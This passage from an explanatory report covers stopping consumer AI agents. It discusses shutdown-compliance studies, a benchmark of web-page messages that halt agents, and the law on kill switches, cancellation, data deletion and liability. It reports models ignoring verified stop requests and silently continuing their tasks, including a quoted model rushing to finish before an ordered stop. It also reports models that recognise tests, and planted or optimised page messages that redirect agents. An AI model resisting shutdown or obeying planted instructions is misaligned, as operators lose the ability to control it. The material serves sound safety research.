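Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) used newer models and more realistic material in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work and tested how seven models responded. The recordings came from two sets of programming tests and from real developers' sessions with a coding agent. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of the three sources, six kinds of request and ten possible points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 trials across the seven models. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorised operator.

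The models failed to stop in 0.8 percent of trials in one set of tests, 3.6 percent in the other and 1.4 percent in the developers' sessions. The team also ran both sets without the signature check and planted false stop requests in files and data that the agents read while working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the set with the higher failure rate.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without signature check | Obeyed a planted stop, without signature check |
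|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to check who was asking, the models tended either to obey planted stop requests or to ignore their operator's. Gemini rarely ignored its operator but obeyed most of the planted requests, while Qwen obeyed none of them but ignored its operator almost half the time. A provider's support staff face the same tradeoff between failing to act on real stop requests and acting on forged ones.

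An agent that obeys any stop request it reads is easy to sabotage. Someone could halt Ana's agent by putting a false request in an email, without breaking into her account. Fable 5's results suggest that a model can avoid both obeying false requests and ignoring real ones if it has a signature to check. It ignored many unsigned requests and almost all planted ones, but obeyed every request when it could check signatures.

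Models didn't always obey a request to stop after verifying it, however. In the developers' sessions, 60.8 percent of the failures, or a little under 1 percent of all trials, came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models gave the unfinished task as their reason. After Kimi was warned that its budget was nearly used up and ordered to stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

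The wording of the request also mattered. With the signature check available, models obeyed most often when the message said the task had been cancelled. This fits Google DeepMind's explanation, because cancelling the task removes the conflict between finishing it and stopping. When a provider tells an agent to stop, it could therefore also say that the task is cancelled.

A provider that watched only for open refusals would miss many failures. In 77 percent of the failures in runs without a signature check, the model carried on with the task without refusing or asking for a delay.

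Biyani and colleagues also tested how easily an observer could recognise the trials as tests, since models may behave better when they detect a test. Two other AI models rated how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The developers' sessions averaged 0.79 with the stop request added, about the same as transcripts of real use (0.81). The programming tests scored about 0.95 and 0.98.

The results cover only programming work, not shopping or mail. The team blocked the models' commands, so a reply agreeing to stop doesn't prove that a running agent would have stopped. An agent that persuaded its user never to ask for a stop would also have received a perfect score.

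### Halting an agent from a website

The operator of an online shop or other website may want to stop a harmful agent without access to its model or software. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that tests whether text on a web page can do this. The paper cites audits of Anthropic's Claude Mythos that found signs that the model recognised shutdown scenarios as tests without saying so. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, good results before release may not guarantee that it will stop when it should.

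The benchmark has 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as collecting personal data and spreading misinformation. The researchers used several models, including one without its safety training, and put one of four messages on the second page each agent visited. The first was a direct command to halt, the second was a legal warning, and the third was a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to trigger a refusal. The fourth, AutoGuard, came from an automated search for text that would lead a model to conclude that its task was illegitimate.

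Some agents refused the harmful request before they saw any message, so the researchers left those trials out of their main measure, the halt rate. For example, if 40 of 100 agents refuse at the start and 30 of the other 60 halt after seeing the message, the halt rate is 50 percent. The researchers also gave 250 harmless tasks to GPT-5.2 to see whether the same messages would stop legitimate work.

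| Message on the page | Average halt rate for harmful agents | Harmless tasks that GPT-5.2 completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Average halt rates varied widely between models. AutoGuard halted Grok-4.3 in 98 percent of trials when the agent could see images, but Gemma4's average across all four messages was only 8.9 percent. When the researchers instructed agents in advance to ignore such messages, AutoGuard's halt rate fell to 16.4 percent and the direct command's to 7.7 percent. Someone deliberately using an agent to do harm could easily add an instruction like that.

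The larger problem for consumers is that the messages can also stop harmless tasks. None of the four reliably separated harmful agents from harmless ones. If Ana's supermarket put the direct command on its website, her agent would almost never finish her grocery order. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting messages to sensitive pages, such as account settings and payments, but an agent that shops for its user has to visit the payment page.

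These figures also apply only if the agent reads the message, which it might not do on a real website. The researchers ran each combination only once, using harmless tasks and a single model.

### What a shutdown control must not depend on

The KILLBENCH messages come from outside the agent but, like a typed "stop", work only if the model complies. Even the better models sometimes carried on after a genuine request, so a shutdown control must not depend on the agent's cooperation. Even if the model does not comply, the provider can halt the agent's virtual machine, a gate such as Meta's Sentinel can block its actions, and a mail service can refuse its access token.

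A provider can still ask the agent to stop first. It might give the agent ten seconds to save a record of unfinished purchases, then end the program whether or not the agent has replied. Refusing would therefore delay the shutdown by only ten seconds.

The stop control also must not depend on a channel the agent can alter. An agent shouldn't be able to edit the software that stops it, renew its own permission or delete the log that shows whether it is still running. Confirmation messages shouldn't go to a mailbox it manages. This is hardest when Ana runs an agent on her own computer with all her permissions, because the agent can probably change anything she can. She could run it under a separate account with fewer permissions and keep the stop control on another device.

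Soares and colleagues warn against relying on such barriers alone, because a sufficiently capable agent might find a way around limits that seemed solid to its designers. They would rather build an agent that has no incentive to try. Nobody can yet guarantee that an agent has no such incentive, so a provider has good reason to use both training and barriers. At home, Ana could plug the computer into a smart plug that she controls from her phone, as long as her agent can't use the plug's app.

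## What the law requires of shutdown controls and identity checks

No law in force in the European Union or the United States clearly requires the provider of Ana's agent to build a stop control that works without the agent's cooperation, though the provider has practical reasons to build one. Ana gets more help from older laws that were not written for agents. Consumer laws let her cancel a contract she made online, and privacy laws let her have her data erased. Both already apply to many consumer agents and limit how much proof of identity a provider can demand.

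### Laws on stopping AI systems

| Text | What it means by stopping | Status | Does it bind consumer agents today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | A halt "in a safe state", using a stop button or similar procedure | Law, but the duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | Four capabilities, including the ability to "shut down" a system, which the bill doesn't define | In committee on 26 November 2026 | No |
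| AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate) | A "kill switch" that the company operates | A senator blocked fast-track passage on 16 September 2026 | No |
| California executive order of 18 September 2026 | An emergency shutoff that could disable a model | Recommendations came out on 18 November; no law yet | No |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre guidance | Cutting an agent's network access and its link to the model, as well as stopping its processes | Published in August 2026 | No, it is advice |

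Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. An agent that books hotels would probably fall outside it. The article requires that the people an organisation assigns to oversee a system be able to stop it. The Act doesn't treat someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes as a "deployer" with its own duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

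In *The Law of Stop*, Perez observes that requirements like this one rarely settle who may stop a system, when, or what counts as a safe state. For an agent, it isn't obvious what a safe state is. If Ana's agent has bought a flight but not yet booked the hotel, stopping it immediately may leave her worse off than letting it finish.

In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Ted Lieu, one of its two sponsors, wants Congress to pass it before the newly elected members take office in January.

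The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require a covered company to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and "shut down" the system. Shutting down presumably means more than stopping the model's output, since the bill lists that separately, but the Department of Homeland Security would have to decide what it means. The department would have 90 days to issue binding rules and 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, so companies might need the capability before anyone had described it in detail.

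The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. A young company that builds an agent on someone else's model would usually not be covered, though the model's maker might be. The bill also exempts companies that offer a system "for personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". The drafters may have had researchers and hobbyists in mind, but a company that sold its agent only to private users could argue that it qualifies.

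After a "covered incident", the department could order a company to use any of the four capabilities. These incidents include ten deaths, $100 million of economic damage, or interference with a lawful instruction to shut down a system. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its operating records, notify affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day. The bill has no rule on when the system may run again.

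The bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might not have applied to that attack.

The Senate bill would let the companies decide whether to use the switch. Its author, John Kennedy, tried to advance it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act, which deals with agents more directly, would have NIST write guidelines for organisations on how to track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. Its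 sponsors had announced the bill but not introduced it by mid-September.

California's legislature passed a shutdown bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill defined a "full shutdown" as halting a model's training and all operation of the model and its derivatives under the developer's control. Copies on other people's computers would have kept running. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible 'kill switch'* (2026), Newsom's reasons included worries about innovation and the bill's exemption of smaller models that could also be dangerous.

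Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 reopened the question but did not require anyone to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The order gave experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts proposed requiring developers of large systems to demonstrate they can shut down their models, and letting the state order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to act. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, so any resulting law would presumably need the signature of Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra.

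The British guidance gives the most practical description of how to stop an agent. According to Gulf News's summary, emergency controls may need to restrict network access and disconnect agents from the computers that run their models. A provider that followed this advice would combine controls that CrowdStrike and MuleSoft sell separately. The guidance is not binding, but a court might consider it when deciding whether a provider had taken reasonable care.

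Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven had binding requirements for stopping AI systems. One Korean law provides for the "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, a term that might include consumer agents. The count doesn't show how many systems each instrument covers. For example, the AI Act's one clause will apply in 27 countries.

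None of the 40 fully covers how several parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when a system may restart. At 12:00, for example, Ana's provider might stop the agent without telling the shop that holds her order, discard the record she needs to cancel the order, and let anyone with her password turn the agent back on.

### Arguments over mandatory shutdown powers

A company may be slow to stop a system that earns it money, and a government without a shutdown law has to improvise. An unpublished export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A statute could establish in advance who can order a shutdown, on what evidence, and how a company can appeal. Lieu also presents his bill as a way to deal with dangerous systems without slowing AI development. In October he argued that people must be able to switch off a system that goes rogue or shows unexpected abilities,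 according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

Paul objected that a broad mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in tools that analyse prescriptions. The Indian Express warns that an abrupt AI shutdown could interrupt daily life because power grids and financial systems depend on one another. Lieu's bill partly addresses this by requiring the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether a backup system could take over. It doesn't mention private users who depend on an agent.

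A government official might also misuse the power to silence a journalist or an opposition campaign. Under Lieu's bill, the department could identify particular accounts for suspension, and the grounds include a risk that the user will break the law or the company's terms of service. The department would first have to find that a covered incident had occurred, and its response would have to be proportionate. However, covered incidents include any "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines broadly enough to include many cases in which an AI system pursues a goal its developer didn't intend.

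The bill gives a right of appeal to the company but not to the users it cuts off. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

A forged government order could stop AI agents for millions of people at once, yet the bill has no procedure for checking that an order is genuine. Leaving the shutdown switch with companies, as Kennedy proposes, avoids some of these dangers but doesn't help when a company refuses to use it.

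A legal duty to provide a stop button also doesn't ensure that anyone presses it. Perez describes a February 2026 accident in which a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston. Passengers walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and the man died ten days later.

For consumer agents, the duty to be able to suspend a single account is more useful and much less disruptive than the power to halt a whole model. But Lieu's bill would let only the company and the department choose which accounts to suspend, so Ana would have no right to make her provider suspend her own agent.

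### Cancelling an agent that a customer signed up for online

If Ana pays for her agent by subscription, the federal Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires her provider to offer "simple mechanisms" for stopping the recurring charges. The Federal Trade Commission's 2024 "click-to-cancel" rule would have required cancelling to be at least as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because of how the commission had adopted it. The statute still applies, and in September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims under it, including that the company had made its Prime subscription hard to cancel.

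California's automatic renewal law is stricter. A company that lets people subscribe online must let them cancel entirely online, without steps that obstruct or delay them. It may ask customers with an account to log in first, but if they can't or won't, it must still let them cancel another way, such as by phone, which would help Ana after a theft.

In California, a provider that signed a customer up online could not lawfully make an office visit the only way to cancel. The federal statute doesn't contain the words "in person", but the provider would also have trouble defending such a requirement as a "simple mechanism" under that law. It could probably offer an office visit as an extra option for customers who have lost every other proof of identity.

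EU law also makes an in-person requirement hard to defend. Since 19 June 2026, Article 11a of the Consumer Rights Directive has required companies that make contracts with consumers online to provide an online withdrawal function. Where the right of withdrawal applies, the function must remain available throughout the withdrawal period, normally 14 days. The customer gives her name, identifies the contract, says where to send an acknowledgement, and confirms the withdrawal. The right can also cover a digital service for which she provides personal data instead of paying, so it may include some free AI agents.

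The EU procedure requires very little proof. An impostor could fill in the form and have the acknowledgement sent to an address Ana never checks. The provider can limit the harm by also notifying her through the contact details it already has, and by keeping the agent's memory for a time after the contract ends.

After the withdrawal period, national laws matter more. Germany, for example, has required a cancellation button for many continuing online contracts since July 2022. Requiring customers to appear in person would defeat the purpose of such a button.

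Cancellation laws cover contracts and payments, not running software. Ana's cancellation may not take effect until the end of the month she has already paid for, and the agent could keep shopping until then. The laws also don't require a provider to restore an agent or erase its memory with as little proof of identity as cancelling requires. A provider could therefore accept Ana's cancellation online, pause the agent at once, and require a security key or recovery code before restoring it.

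### How much proof privacy law allows before deletion

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when a company no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent its use depended on. The company can keep data that another law requires it to retain. It normally has one month to respond, and can take up to two more for complex requests.

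Article 12(6) lets a company ask for additional information to confirm someone's identity only if it has "reasonable doubts" about who is making the request. A policy of suspecting every customer doesn't meet that standard. The regulation's introductory text mentions login credentials as one way to identify someone. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, says in its guidance on data access requests that asking for copies of identity documents is generally inappropriate unless strictly necessary. Article 12(6) also applies to deletion requests, so a provider that demanded a passport from everyone who made one would probably break the law.

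California's privacy regulations require companies verifying a requester's identity to consider how sensitive the data is, how much harm a false request could do, and how likely fraud is. An agent's memory could easily contain both family photographs, which under the regulations may require a "reasonably high degree of certainty" about identity before deletion, and browsing history, which may require less.

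The table applies the two sets of rules to Ana's agent.

| Situation | Under the GDPR | Under California's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is signed in and nothing looks suspicious | The provider normally has no grounds to demand more proof | The provider must make her authenticate again, but should generally avoid asking for new information |
| Someone reset her password an hour ago from an unfamiliar device | The provider may ask for what it needs to resolve its doubt | If the provider suspects fraud, it must not delete anything until further checks show that the request is genuine |
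| Ana can't sign in | The provider may ask for proof linked to the account, such as a recovery code | The provider can compare details she gives with its records; it may ask for more matches when a false deletion would do more harm |

Matching personal details is a weak identity check when an agent has access to the user's mailbox. The hackers who erased Mat Honan's devices had his billing address and the last digits of his card, and Ana's agent could find similar details in her receipts. Under California's rules, companies must also consider whether someone could fake the information. A provider that stores years of mail and purchases therefore has a good argument for requesting a recovery code instead.

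An in-person check would be hardest to justify as a routine requirement. Under the GDPR, the provider would need to explain why a security key or recovery code could not resolve its doubt about the user's identity. California's rules bar companies from making people pay for verification, so a company can't demand a notarised statement unless it covers the notary's fee. The same might apply to the cost of travelling to the provider's office, though the regulations don't mention travel.

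Privacy law also complicates linking a passport to an account at sign-up. The GDPR's introductory text advises companies not to keep personal data solely to respond to possible future requests. An optional identity record would be easier to defend than a compulsory one, particularly if the provider discarded the passport scan after checking it and kept a note of the check.

The two-week wait before deletion suggested earlier probably complies with both the GDPR and California law if the provider has a good reason for it. The GDPR sets a one-month limit but also requires erasure "without undue delay", so the provider shouldn't use that month as a waiting period without a reason. California normally allows 45 days for a response and lets companies ask users to confirm an online deletion request in a second step. But that confirmation adds little protection if it goes to the mailbox Ana's agent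 reads.

None of this gives a provider a reason to delay a pause, because a pause doesn't erase anything. When a provider relies on Ana's consent to read her mail, Article 7 of the GDPR also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. If she granted access with two taps on her phone, the provider can't make her visit an office to withdraw it.

### Who pays when an agent isn't stopped

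In October 2026, the large US banks JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said they would block AI agents that log in as their customers, according to the law firm Hunton. Schwab told Bloomberg that it stops 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move clients' money. Wells Fargo still allows agents, but its terms from 24 November make customers responsible for whatever an agent does. Although Chase blocks agents, it has similar terms from 1 January 2027, under which an agent's instructions count as the customer's own.

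Suppose Ana gave her agent her bank login and deactivated the agent at 12:00, but a helper agent that was still signed in moved $400 out of her account at 12:20. Under terms like Wells Fargo's, the bank could treat the transfer as one she authorised.

Federal law may protect Ana if she also told the bank. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers, usually limits a customer's liability for unauthorised transfers. A transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave her login to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. If Ana phoned the bank at 12:05, she would have a strong argument that the 12:20 transfer was unauthorised. Telling only the agent's provider might not be enough.

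It is unclear how courts would apply the regulation's word "person" to software. But federal law prevents banks from using their contracts to remove customers' rights under these rules, so a bank would have difficulty relying on its terms to charge Ana for transfers made after her notice.

The bank must also be able to act on Ana's call. Recording that she has revoked the agent's permission won't keep the agent out if it can still log in with her password. Hunton recommends that staff note the agent's name and provider, and that banks be able to change the customer's login credentials and reset her registered devices. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy to signal when an agent is acting for a customer, which might eventually let a bank block the agent without disabling Ana's own login.

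Ana might also try to recover her loss from the agent's provider. Her chances would depend on the provider's terms, local law and whether she could show that the provider failed to carry out her instruction to stop. In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation if a defective product destroys their personal data, but it generally doesn't cover a purely financial loss such as the missing $400.

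Telling a shop that her agent placed an order would probably not help Ana. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Air Canada was a business using a chatbot to serve customers, so the case doesn't decide what a private user owes, but a shop could similarly argue that Ana is responsible for her agent's order.

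A person can also remain legally responsible for a time after revoking permission. If a human representative loses the authority to act for someone but then makes a deal with a shop that reasonably believes the authority continues, the shop can often still enforce the deal against the person represented. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose an independent register that ties each AI agent to a responsible person or company. Software would check the agent's legal authority each time it acted, and revocation, which they call "the legal kill switch", would end that authority.

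With such a register, Ana could end her agent's authority at 12:00. A shop that checked at 12:01 would know not to accept a new order in her name, and could not reasonably claim to have been misled. The order the shop accepted at 11:55 would still be valid, and Ana could cancel it only under the shop's rules.

The register would also need a reliable way to recognise Ana, since an impostor who could revoke her agent's authority could also forge a stop that way. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the system among its limits. For example, a shop that never consulted the register could accept the agent's order at 12:01 and charge Ana's card, leaving her to dispute the payment. Testing the system in practice is still an open question.
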